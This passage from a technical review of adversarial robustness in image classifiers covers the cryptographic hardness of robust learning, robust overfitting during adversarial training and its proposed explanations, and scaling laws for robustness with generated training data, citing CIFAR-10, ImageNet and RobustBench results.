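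Anyone who knows the two primes can recognize the generator's output. Without them, no polynomial-time algorithm can do much better than guessing under the quadratic residuosity assumption, which is standard in cryptography. The primes form a secret key of about $n$ bits, and on the order of $n$ examples contain enough information to identify it. As before, an extra bit that reveals the label makes standard learning easy.

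Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found that the key in this example can be used to check whether an exact string came from the generator, but does not help to repair a string with altered bits. The classifier therefore has to try every possible set of alterations. For 1,000 bits, there are about 166 million ways to alter three and about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to alter ten, so the robust classifier is fast only against a constant number of altered bits.

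Degwekar and colleagues solve this with error-correcting codes, which store information redundantly so that a decoder can restore altered bits. They obtain a task with the following properties:

- An efficient algorithm learns an accurate classifier.
- An efficient robust classifier exists that tolerates changes to one eighth of the bits.
- No efficient algorithm can learn a classifier that does better than guessing under attack.

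The only assumption is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nearly all of modern cryptography needs at least this assumption. A second task relies on a stronger assumption and tolerates fewer changes, but an efficient learner can generate new labelled examples from both of its classes. Learning the distribution well is therefore not enough for robust classification. In a third task, no efficient robust classifier exists, although a slow one does.

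These results concern total computing time. Montasser's lower bound on RERM runs, by contrast, treats each run as a single step.

### How far the hard examples are from natural tasks

Most of the hard tasks above are built the same way. Each starts with a problem that is already hard without an attacker, adds a small feature that reveals the answer, and lets the attacker erase that feature. These tasks prove that robust learning can be far harder than standard learning, but they don't show that images contain a problem of this kind. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn say the most important open question for their thesis is whether this hardness also occurs for natural distributions, and they note that researchers don't agree on what a natural distribution of images is.

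People classify images quickly and are hard to fool with tiny changes. This suggests that efficient robust classifiers exist, but it does not show that an efficient algorithm can learn one from a training set.

Degwekar and colleagues give a reason to expect that learning is feasible too. They prove a converse to their examples, showing that if a task has an efficient robust classifier but no polynomial-time algorithm can learn one, the task yields a one-way function. If classifying animals were such a task, animal photographs could be used as a basis for encryption. They would find this very surprising, and suggest that for natural tasks an efficient learning algorithm probably exists but nobody has found it yet.

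Their converse uses a strict definition of hardness, in which one efficient attacker must defeat every efficient learner. A task could be hard in a weaker sense, where each classifier requires a different attack, without providing any cryptography. The theory also counts every polynomial-time algorithm as efficient, even one whose running time grows as the tenth power of the input size, which nobody could run on images with thousands of pixels.

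## Robust overfitting during adversarial training

Training for longer can also make a network less robust. In ordinary deep learning, practitioners usually train for as long as they can, because the error on new images keeps falling or levels off. In adversarial training, robust test error often falls at first and then rises partway through, while robust training error keeps falling. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, called this effect robust overfitting and measured it on four image datasets.

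### Best and final robust error

In their main experiment, Rice and colleagues trained a large image network, a Wide ResNet, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. They used ten-step PGD at radius 8/255 for both training and testing. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, to a tenth of its value at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training.

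The table compares the checkpoint (the saved state of the network) with the lowest robust test error to the average of the last five epochs. All attacks are ℓ∞ attacks. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.

| Dataset | Radius | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Standard error, best | Standard error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
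| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On the first three datasets, standard error fell slightly while robust error rose, so tracking only standard accuracy would not reveal the problem. On ImageNet, both errors rose. The ImageNet figures are less precise because Rice and colleagues continued training a published network instead of training one from scratch, and its final robust error had a standard deviation of almost 9 points across the last five epochs. Against ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, robust error rose less, from 28.4% to 31.1%.

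The sudden drop in the learning rate is not the cause of robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues also tried schedules that lower the rate gradually, and robust test error still rose after reaching its minimum, which was higher than with the sudden drop.

Catastrophic overfitting, the failure of single-step (FGSM) training to protect against PGD, is a separate problem that already appears on the training images.

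### Early stopping and the gains of newer methods

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means using a checkpoint from before the decline. Rice and colleagues found that it accounted for much of the progress researchers had credited to new training methods. TRADES, for example, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which many regarded as a substantial improvement over ordinary adversarial training, but that figure came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%.

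Under the same 20-step attack and on the same architecture, ordinary adversarial training with early stopping had an error of 42.3%, slightly lower than the published TRADES result. Under Rice and colleagues' slightly stronger attack, the errors were 43.2% for ordinary adversarial training and 45.0% for TRADES. They concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent improvements over PGD training.

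These comparisons pick the checkpoint with the lowest error on the test set, which makes the reported error somewhat too low. To measure this effect, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images as a validation set and trained a smaller network, a ResNet-18, on the rest. The checkpoint with the best validation result had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint on the test set. Choosing on test data therefore explains very little of the 8-point difference between the best and final checkpoints on CIFAR-10. The effect may be larger on ImageNet, where the error fluctuates so much that the lowest value is partly luck.

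Early stopping also saves computation, since the best CIFAR-10 checkpoint comes about halfway through training. It lowered standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 by half a percentage point.

### Regularization, augmentation and larger networks

Rice and colleagues then tested whether the usual defences against overfitting worked as well. They trained the ResNet-18 with penalties on the size of the weights (ℓ1 and ℓ2 regularization), with cutout, which masks part of each image, and with mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. In another test, they added the 500,000 unlabelled images that Carmon and colleagues had collected. The table gives results for the best setting of each method.

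| Method | Robust error, best | Robust error, final |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation data | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| ℓ1 regularization | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| ℓ2 regularization | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Unlabelled images | 40.2% | 47.1% |

(For ℓ2 regularization, another table in the paper prints a final error of 51.4%, but the difference of 8.8 points listed beside it fits 55.2%.)

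None of the methods had a lower error at the end of training than early stopping did. Penalties prevented robust overfitting only when they were strong enough to make the network fit so poorly that its training error was as high as its test error. Only the combination of unlabelled images and early stopping clearly improved on early stopping alone. With the unlabelled images, robust error did not rise steadily late in training, but it varied by almost 10 points from one epoch to the next.

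Larger networks were more robust but still overfitted. Doubling the width of the Wide ResNet lowered the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final robust error from 51.4% to 48.8%. Larger networks and longer training both allowed a closer fit to the training set, but only longer training reduced robustness on new images.

### Memorized hard examples

Several explanations attribute robust overfitting to a minority of training images that the network can fit only by memorizing them. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that the labels of these images are in effect noisy. A one-hot label assigns probability 1 to one class and 0 to all others. For some images, a network cannot predict the label this confidently everywhere in the perturbation set, even though a person would agree with the label. Late in training, the network memorizes these labels anyway, which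 makes it less robust on new images. Two observations support this. Robust overfitting did not occur at a small perturbation radius, where confident labels are more appropriate, and different networks had high adversarial losses on the same training images.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, explain why an attack makes hard images even harder. In a linear classifier with cross-entropy loss, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to $1-\sigma(s)$, where $s$ is the score for the correct class and $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose an attacker lowers every score by 1. For an easy example whose score drops from 5 to 4, this factor grows from 0.007 to 0.018. For a hard example whose score drops from 1 to 0, it grows from 0.27 to 0.50, a far larger gain in influence over training.

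To test the effect of such examples, Lee and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network misclassified them during training. They then removed either the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest before adversarial training.

| Images removed | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

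Removing a fifth of the training images made the network more robust only if they were the hardest ones, and removing those also lowered standard accuracy by 2.5 points. Hard images therefore seem to improve standard accuracy but reduce robustness, which would explain why standard and robust error moved in opposite directions late in Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run. The timing in Lee and colleagues' experiment is also consistent with this explanation. Robust test accuracy began to fall just when the network began to fit the hardest training images, while its accuracy on the easiest ones stayed the same.

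Models can learn from the hardest images with standard training but not with adversarial training. Standard training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave 77.60% accuracy, almost as high as the 78.46% from the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the hardest images gave 8.68% robust accuracy, below the 10% expected from random guessing, while the easiest gave 39.56%.

Lee and colleagues also compared networks trained with and without the 5,000 hardest images. Under attack, the networks trained with these images classified up to 100% of them correctly, while the others classified 0% correctly. The 0% is weaker evidence of memorization than it seems, because the researchers chose images that networks tend to get wrong.

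### Why standard accuracy survives

In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Li and Li (2023) offer two reasons why memorizing training images often does not also damage standard accuracy. They use "robust overfitting" to mean a large robust generalization gap at the end of training, whether or not test robustness was higher earlier.

Their first argument is about network size. An accurate classifier that is not robust can be patched to return the correct training label throughout the perturbation balls around the $N$ training images, with its answers unchanged elsewhere. The patched classifier has no robust training error. Almost every new image lies outside those balls, so on new images it is as accurate, and as vulnerable, as before. If the classes are well separated, a network needs only about $ND$ extra parameters for the patches, where $D$ is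 the number of input values. By an extension of the lower bound of Li, Jin and colleagues, a classifier that is robust on new images can require a size exponential in $D$. Memorization may therefore be the only way for a network of practical size to fit the training set under attack.

Li and Li also trained Wide ResNets of different widths on CIFAR-10. Robust training accuracy rose from 64% for the narrowest network to 99.6% for a network ten times as wide. As width increased, the robust generalization gap stayed large at first and shrank gradually only in the widest networks.

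A small patched classifier may exist without training ever finding it. The second argument therefore follows gradient descent in a simplified model. Each image consists of several patches. One patch contains a signal of strength $\alpha$ whose sign gives the label, and the others contain random noise. A two-layer convolutional network raises its response to each patch to a power $q$ of at least 2, and the attacker can remove nearly all of the signal. Training has three phases:

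1. The network learns the signal until it classifies unmodified images correctly.
2. Learning of the signal almost stops. If the attacker removes 99% of the signal and $q=3$, the response to what remains is a millionth of the original response. Attacked images therefore provide almost no gradient for learning the signal further.
3. The loss on attacked training images is still high, so the network reduces it by memorizing the noise in each one.

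The trained network uses the signal to classify unmodified new images correctly. An attack removes almost all of the signal, and the noise the network memorized in training does not help because a new image has different noise. Li and Li prove that the standard test error and the robust training error approach zero, while the robust test error is at least about ½.

The proof assumes that the attack is almost as strong as the signal, and Li and Li's simulation sets the two equal. After fitting all 20 training examples under attack, the network had 98.5% standard test accuracy and 17.5% robust test accuracy. But an attacker of that strength can erase the signal, so no classifier could have been robust on new data. The simulation therefore shows that memorization occurs, but not that it displaced a more robust solution.

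### Noise that gives the attacker a new direction

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, extend this model to explain why a network can lose robustness after acquiring it. Each of their training images contains either a feature that the network can learn or only a feature that it cannot represent. If every image has the learnable feature, the network learns it and reaches a small loss without memorizing noise, and robust test error approaches zero. If a few images lack that feature, the network can reduce their loss only by memorizing their noise, and robust test error rises to about ½. This happens even if the number of such images grows only logarithmically with the dimension.

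Memorizing noise also makes the network less robust on new images that do have the learnable feature. To memorize noise, the network gives weight to the direction of that noise. An unmodified new image contains unrelated noise, which hardly activates these weights, so standard accuracy changes little. But an attacker can add a small perturbation in exactly that direction and outweigh the signal. Memorization thus reduces the margin, the distance from a new image to the decision boundary.

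To find such images in CIFAR-10, Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of one architecture, using six methods with ten random seeds each. They examined every network at the epoch when it was most robust. For ResNet-18, all 60 networks misclassified the same 5,217 training images, about a tenth of the dataset, and all 60 classified another 21,899 correctly. Lee and Chung call the first group robustly unlearnable and the second robustly learnable. They then built training sets in which 0% to 20% of the images were unlearnable. The more unlearnable images a training set contained, the more test robustness a network lost during ordinary adversarial training.

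### Features shared between classes

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) proposes that robust overfitting occurs because the network comes to rely less on features shared by several classes. This mechanism does not depend on hard images. Wheels, for example, appear on both cars and trucks. They help to distinguish a car from a frog or a ship, but they also raise the score for "truck", and a car's one-hot label penalizes any probability given to trucks. Early in training, relying on wheels still reduces the loss overall. Once the loss is small, the network can reduce it further only by relying less on wheels and more on features unique to cars. It then has fewer features to rely on when an attacker changes a new image.

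Wei and colleagues measured how much a network uses features that classes share. For each class, they recorded how much every feature in the last layer contributed to that class's score on attacked test images. They then computed the cosine similarity of these contributions between each pair of classes and added up the positive values. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, this measure rose until epoch 108, when the network was most robust, and had fallen substantially by the end. The decline was larger at larger attack radii. In one example, maps of the image regions behind each decision showed that the most robust checkpoint used the whole car, including the wheels, while the last checkpoint used only the roof and misclassified the car under attack.

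Shared features and robustness decline together in these measurements. Memorization could cause both declines, so the measurements do not establish that losing the features reduces robustness.

### Small losses and sharp minima

Yu and colleagues (2022) trace robust overfitting to training examples whose adversarial loss is already small. On this view, the network becomes less robust because it continues to fit examples it already classifies well. Their method keeps the network from fitting these examples too closely.

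Another explanation concerns the weights. At a sharp minimum, the training loss is low but rises steeply when the weights change slightly. The loss on new data is a slightly different function of the weights, so it may already be high at the same point. Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, looks for flatter minima by attacking the weights as well as the images:

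$$\min_\theta\;\max_{v}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{x'\in U(x_i)}L(\theta+v,\,x',\,y_i)$$

Before each update, the method shifts the weights by $v$ in the direction that raises the adversarial loss. This shift must be small relative to the weights. The method then computes the gradient at the shifted weights and applies the update to the original weights. Yu and colleagues combined this method with their own.

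Sharpness is compatible with the other explanations because it describes the weights that training reaches, while the others concern the examples or features that lead training there. For example, a network might reach a sharp minimum because it memorizes hard images.

### Where the explanations disagree

Two findings fit nearly all of these accounts. Robust overfitting is milder at small radii, and softer labels, which spread some probability over other classes, reduce it. Both would be expected if the cause were unsuitable labels, unlearnable images or the loss of shared features, so neither helps to choose between these three.

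Lee and colleagues' removal experiment comes closest to separating hard examples from small-loss examples. If easy images caused the damage, removing them should have improved robustness, but it lowered robust accuracy by 2 points. The test is not decisive, because small-loss images also include hard ones that the network has memorized. Limiting how closely the network fits small-loss examples might work by preventing this memorization.

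A second disagreement is whether hard images are a property of the dataset or of the network. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* describes them as intrinsic to the dataset. Lee and Chung found that the number of unlearnable images depends on the architecture, falling from 8,979 for a small network, MobileNet-V2, to 1,559 for the largest Wide ResNet they tested. They conclude that larger networks can learn more of the dataset robustly. This conclusion is open to doubt because the number of images that all 60 networks classified correctly also fell, from 19,385 to 16,397. Results for the remaining images therefore varied more between the large networks, possibly because each had already memorized a different selection of images by its best epoch.

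The loss of shared features cannot fully explain robust overfitting in theory, because the models of Li and Li and of Lee and Chung lose robustness with only two classes, where a feature common to both is useless. Adversarial training on two CIFAR-10 classes would test the explanation directly. If the loss of shared features is the main cause, robust overfitting should largely disappear. The experiment with unlearnable images also counts against this explanation, since one-hot labels penalize shared features in easy images too, but the loss of robustness grew with the proportion of unlearnable images.

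The sample-size results for Gaussian data explain why a robust generalization gap exists, but not why it widens as training continues. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, nevertheless treat finite sampling as a primary cause of robust overfitting. Their training method guards against both perturbed images and a limited difference between the training sample and the true distribution. They report that it substantially reduces the overfitting.

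Their theorem bounds how far the robust test loss can exceed the training loss, but the guarantee is weak for images. The bound must allow a difference larger than roughly the number of small balls needed to cover all possible images, divided by the number of training images. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that CIFAR-10 images vary in about 26 independent ways. Even with only two balls per dimension, covering them would take about 67 million ($2^{26}$) balls, compared with 50,000 training images. A difference that large would make the bound useless.

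### Softer labels and the choice of teacher

Besides early stopping, the best-documented remedy is to replace one-hot labels with softer ones. In adversarial distillation, a student network trains on attacked images to match the probabilities given by a teacher network that has already been trained to be robust. Wei and colleagues cite a result in which this approach raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%. In their own distillation experiment, the use of shared features hardly changed between the best and last checkpoints.

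The choice of teacher can reverse the effect. Lee and Chung found that a teacher saved at its most robust epoch reduced robust overfitting in the student, while the same network saved at the end of training made it worse. In their theory, this happens because a teacher that is confident on unlearnable images forces the student to memorize them, as one-hot labels do, while an uncertain teacher does not.

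They compared two public robust networks as teachers, using entropy to measure how uncertain each was on the unlearnable images. The first had an entropy of 0.059 and the second 1.882. For each of five published distillation methods, the table gives the student's final accuracy under AutoAttack and how many points of robust accuracy it lost after its peak.

| Method | Confident teacher: AutoAttack | Lost after peak | Uncertain teacher: AutoAttack | Lost after peak |
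|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 8.04 | 49.62% | 0.40 |
| IAD | 40.49% | 7.62 | 48.66% | 0.71 |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 7.42 | 49.86% | 0.31 |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 8.03 | 52.08% | 0.50 |
| IGDM | 43.91% | 5.06 | 52.73% | 0.71 |

With the uncertain teacher, robust overfitting almost disappeared for every method. Average standard accuracy was nearly the same with both teachers (84.3% and 85.1%), as expected if memorized noise mainly harms robustness. The two teachers also differ in architecture and training, so this comparison alone does not isolate the effect of uncertainty. Across a wider set of public networks, however, students were more robust when the teacher was more uncertain on unlearnable images, and less robust when the teacher had higher AutoAttack accuracy.

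Lee and colleagues apply the same idea without a teacher. They keep all the images but soften each label in proportion to how hard the image is, because removing hard images lowers standard accuracy, and removing more than about a fifth of the dataset also begins to lower robustness.

Preventing robust overfitting does not close the robust generalization gap. Even with the uncertain teacher, the students' final robust accuracy was on average 28 points higher on training images than on test images.

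## What generated data and more compute buy on image benchmarks

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 47% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack at radius 8/255. The best network of 2024 reached 74%. These figures understate the progress because the first was measured with PGD and the second with AutoAttack, which is stronger. According to RobustBench, the network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack, almost 30 points below the best network of 2024.

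The table shows this rise for one family of networks, the Wide ResNets. The first number in each name is the network's depth, and the second is its width relative to a basic version.

| Year | Network | Generated training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 88.54% | 64.20% |
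| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first 13 points came from larger networks and better training, including early stopping, with no additional images. The later gains came with images from generative models.

### Images from generative models

A generative model learns from a set of images to produce similar new ones. The most successful type here is the diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal et al., 2021) added 100 million generated images to CIFAR-10. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang et al., 2023) used half as many images from a better generator and gained more than 4 points in both standard and robust accuracy.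 This suggests that the quality of the images matters as well as their number, although the training methods also differed.

These generators learned from CIFAR-10's own training images, and RobustBench lists the resulting networks as trained without extra data. The 50,000 original images must therefore contain enough information to reach a robust accuracy of about 70%, at least when the learner also has the assumptions about images built into a diffusion model. A better method could thus achieve much higher robust accuracy from the same images than the 47% reached in 2018.

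Standard accuracy rose too, from 85.29% to 93.25% on the same architecture. Carmon and colleagues' robust self-training with real unlabelled images had also improved both standard and robust accuracy.

### A formula for size, data and image quality

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) carried out 238 training runs to find out how far this approach can go. They used eight Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters and trained most of them on 5 to 100 million generated images. With rare exceptions, a run used each image only once, so the results show what a new image adds.

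They varied the quality of the images by using three generators and by limiting one of them to fewer denoising steps. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images in the features of an image-recognition network. An FID of zero means the statistics match exactly. The seven sets of images had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54.

For a network with $N$ parameters that trains on $D$ images with an FID of $q$, their fitted formula for the test loss is

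$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+q)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+q)^{0.16}.$$

The loss is the TRADES loss with $\beta=5$, which combines performance with and without an attack. A larger network reduces the first term, and more images reduce the second. The third term depends only on image quality. Worse images raise the third term and shrink the second, so adding more of them can remove less of the loss.

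Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the constants to runs with four of the seven sets of images. The formula also predicted the losses for two sets not used in the fit. It did poorly on the lowest-quality images, for which they needed a more complicated formula.

They also found that accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack is close to $1.2575-0.7496L$. Their best network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million samples, with one original CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. The generated samples came from a set of 300 million different images. With $q=1.65$, the three terms of $L$ are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, which gives a predicted accuracy of about 74%. The network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, which typically gives an accuracy about 1 point lower than this PGD attack does.

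The third term makes up about four fifths of that loss, so further scaling would help little. Using ten times as many parameters and ten times as many images would take a hundred times the computation and raise the predicted accuracy only to about 78%.

Each training step is also expensive. A backward pass costs about twice as much as a forward pass, so an ordinary step costs the equivalent of three forward passes. With TRADES and ten attack steps, the cost is 27:

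- The attack takes 21, with two for each of its ten steps and one for the unmodified image. Each step is relatively cheap because it computes the gradient for the image and not for the weights.
- The TRADES loss takes two more forward passes, on the original and the attacked image.
- The weight update takes four, because its backward pass covers both images.

Adversarial training therefore takes about nine times as much computation as standard training here, somewhat less than the eleven times suggested by simply counting passes. Training the best network took more than $10^{21}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are individual additions and multiplications.

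The formula also indicates how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and data. With good images, both should grow at roughly the same rate. By this standard, the record network of 2023 was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Using the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a smaller network (79 million parameters instead of 267 million) on more images, and its robust accuracy was 71.59%, almost a percentage point higher. Another of their networks reached 71.7% without training on any original CIFAR-10 images.

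### The predicted plateau

With unlimited parameters and images, only the third term of the formula remains. Converting this term to accuracy gives a different upper limit for each level of image quality.

| FID of the training images | Highest predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 14.26 | 70% |
| 6.79 | 76% |
| 1.65 (best generator used) | 84% |
| 0 (same statistics as real images) | 90% |

Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with a perfect generator. They put human accuracy at about the same level and estimate that a network would need roughly $10^{30}$ FLOPs to match it. That is about 3,000 years of computation on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. With the published constants, the formula gives about 89% at this budget, slightly below human accuracy.

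The plateau depends on the formula used. Two of the three formulas in the study include a loss term that neither model size nor data can reduce. They put the accuracy limit for perfect images at 90% and 87%. The third is a plain power law in the amount of computation, with no lower limit on the loss. At $10^{25}$ FLOPs with an existing generator, the plain power law predicts a loss of 0.50, or about 88% accuracy, while the others predict 0.61 and 0.63, or about 80%. All the training runs used far less computation than this, so they can't settle which formula is right.

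### Perturbed images that no longer fit their label

The formulas do not explain why there should be a limit. Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some perturbed images no longer match their labels. They took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network and asked three people and OpenAI's GPT-4 to classify the perturbed versions. The three people then classified the originals, and their average accuracy was 25% lower on the perturbed images.

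If people classified the other 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole perturbed test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 correctly classified 44.12% of the images that had fooled the network, so its overall accuracy would be 85.31% under the same assumption.

An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly, or one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of them, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the perturbation had made, say, a horse look like a dog. The rest no longer showed any object clearly. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

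This casts doubt on the choice of radius. Croce and colleagues chose 8/255 for RobustBench because they assumed that such small changes preserve the correct label. The training attack can also produce invalid images, so adversarial training may sometimes teach a network the wrong answer.

The study is small, and all three participants were members of the research team. The 90.46% is also an optimistic estimate of human robustness, since AutoAttack generated the perturbations to fool the network, and an attack aimed at people might fool them more often.

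The invalid images also do not rule out a score above 90%. Yang and colleagues found that no two differently labelled training images in CIFAR-10 are close enough for their perturbation sets to overlap at this radius. A classifier could in principle return the original label for every perturbed image, including those that people would label differently, but its score would then no longer measure agreement with human judgement. Most of the network's errors have another cause, since 1,902 of its 2,629 failures were on valid images.

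### More compute or more data

A smaller study of computation came to a similar conclusion a year earlier. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the size, loss, activation function, number of attack steps and length of training. Some runs added a million generated images. For the best networks at each level of computation, they found

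$$\text{robust accuracy}=50.86\times(\text{FLOPs})^{0.01}.$$

Accuracy grew as computation to the power 0.01, so doubling the computation multiplies accuracy by 1.007, which would raise 60% to 60.4%. Carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to the computation, with an exponent of 0.95. The fit is rough ($R^2=0.76$) and covers only a hundredfold range of computation.

The formula of Debenedetti and colleagues has no plateau, but over a moderate range it agrees with that of Bartoldson and colleagues. Starting from 73.7%, a hundredfold increase in computation gives about 77% by Debenedetti's formula and 78% by Bartoldson's. The agreement is partly luck, because Debenedetti and colleagues report the exponent to only one significant digit.

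They also trained a model to predict robust accuracy from the training settings. The most useful predictors were the use of generated images, the loss and the number of network parameters. The loss and weight averaging made a large difference in training without generated images, but they mattered less in training with generated images, where network size mattered more.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, separated the effect of data from that of computation. They trained networks whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, which let them certify robustness within an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). Unlike AutoAttack accuracy, certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

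In experiments on subsets of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified robust accuracy. Smaller subsets got more training passes, so the total computation stayed the same. More computation on the same images helped much less, and its effect levelled off.

Adding generated images kept raising certified accuracy, but the gains were smaller when the network stayed the same size. If each doubling of the training data had added 5 points, a million generated images would have raised certified accuracy from 62% to about 84%. The best published network of this type used that many and reached 78.1%.

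The networks had enough capacity to fit the training data. Prach and Lampert trained one that reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at a radius of 1, about seven times the usual radius, but it did much worse on test images. They add that a much larger dataset might still require a larger network.

They also looked for signals that robust networks cannot use. Principal component analysis splits the images into 3,072 independent directions, ordered by how much the images vary along each.

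| Directions kept | Share of variance | Standard test accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The standard and certified accuracies come from different networks. The 2,560 weakest directions contain only 2% of the variance, yet they are enough for an ordinary network to reach 85% accuracy. Like the weak features in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, these directions are of little use to a robust network. The stronger directions might be enough for a learner with more data, so this does not show that robustness must reduce accuracy on real images.

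Prach and Lampert do not expect collecting images alone to solve the problem. They estimate that CIFAR-10 images vary in about 28 independent ways. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image would then need at least $10^{31}$ training images to ensure that every new image has a neighbour at a distance of about 1.

All three studies find that more data improves robustness and that the returns from more computation alone diminish quickly. Their results also suggest that networks have to grow to make full use of generated images. The studies agree less on what ultimately limits robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid images at an ℓ∞ radius that allows Euclidean distances of up to 1.7, twelve times the radius that Prach and Lampert used, so such images are unlikely to explain the low certified accuracy at the smaller radius.

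### Standings in 2026

The record of 73.71% still stood on RobustBench in April 2026. The table shows the leading networks for each type of attack. The last column gives the highest standard accuracy of any ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison.

| Dataset and attack | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
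| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The ImageNet and ℓ2 figures may be too high, because both come from AutoAttack alone, on networks with a modification called MeanSparse. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a tailored attack lowered the robust accuracy of two MeanSparse networks by 2 and 3 points.

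Recent papers have tried to improve the balance between accuracy and robustness in smaller networks. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, found that after adversarial training, successful attacks change a network's output scores less, on average, than unsuccessful ones. They argue that training already makes the network's response to hard images too uniform and that its decision boundary is in the wrong place. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, weakened the training attack only on images close to the decision boundary. Standard accuracy depended on the strength of the attack on these images, but robust accuracy hardly changed. Both papers propose training methods based on these findings and test them on networks no larger than WideResNet-34-10.

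Progress has been slow so far, as forecast, but this is weak evidence for the formulas. Bunzel notes that the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard has no later attempt with more images or computation. The predicted plateau near 90% is 16 points above the best result, and nobody has tested it.

### The remaining gap in standard accuracy

The leading robust network on CIFAR-10 is 5.8 points less accurate on unmodified images than the best ordinary one. It misclassifies 6.32% of the test images, more than twelve times the ordinary network's 0.50%. The accuracy gap is 4.0 points for the ℓ2 attack, 12.2 points on ImageNet and 20.9 points on CIFAR-100.

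Part of this difference arises because the best ordinary networks have other architectures and some also use extra data. Bunzel therefore also compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. For exact matches, the average gap was 7.9 points across 41 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points across 30 networks on ImageNet. These averages include many older networks.

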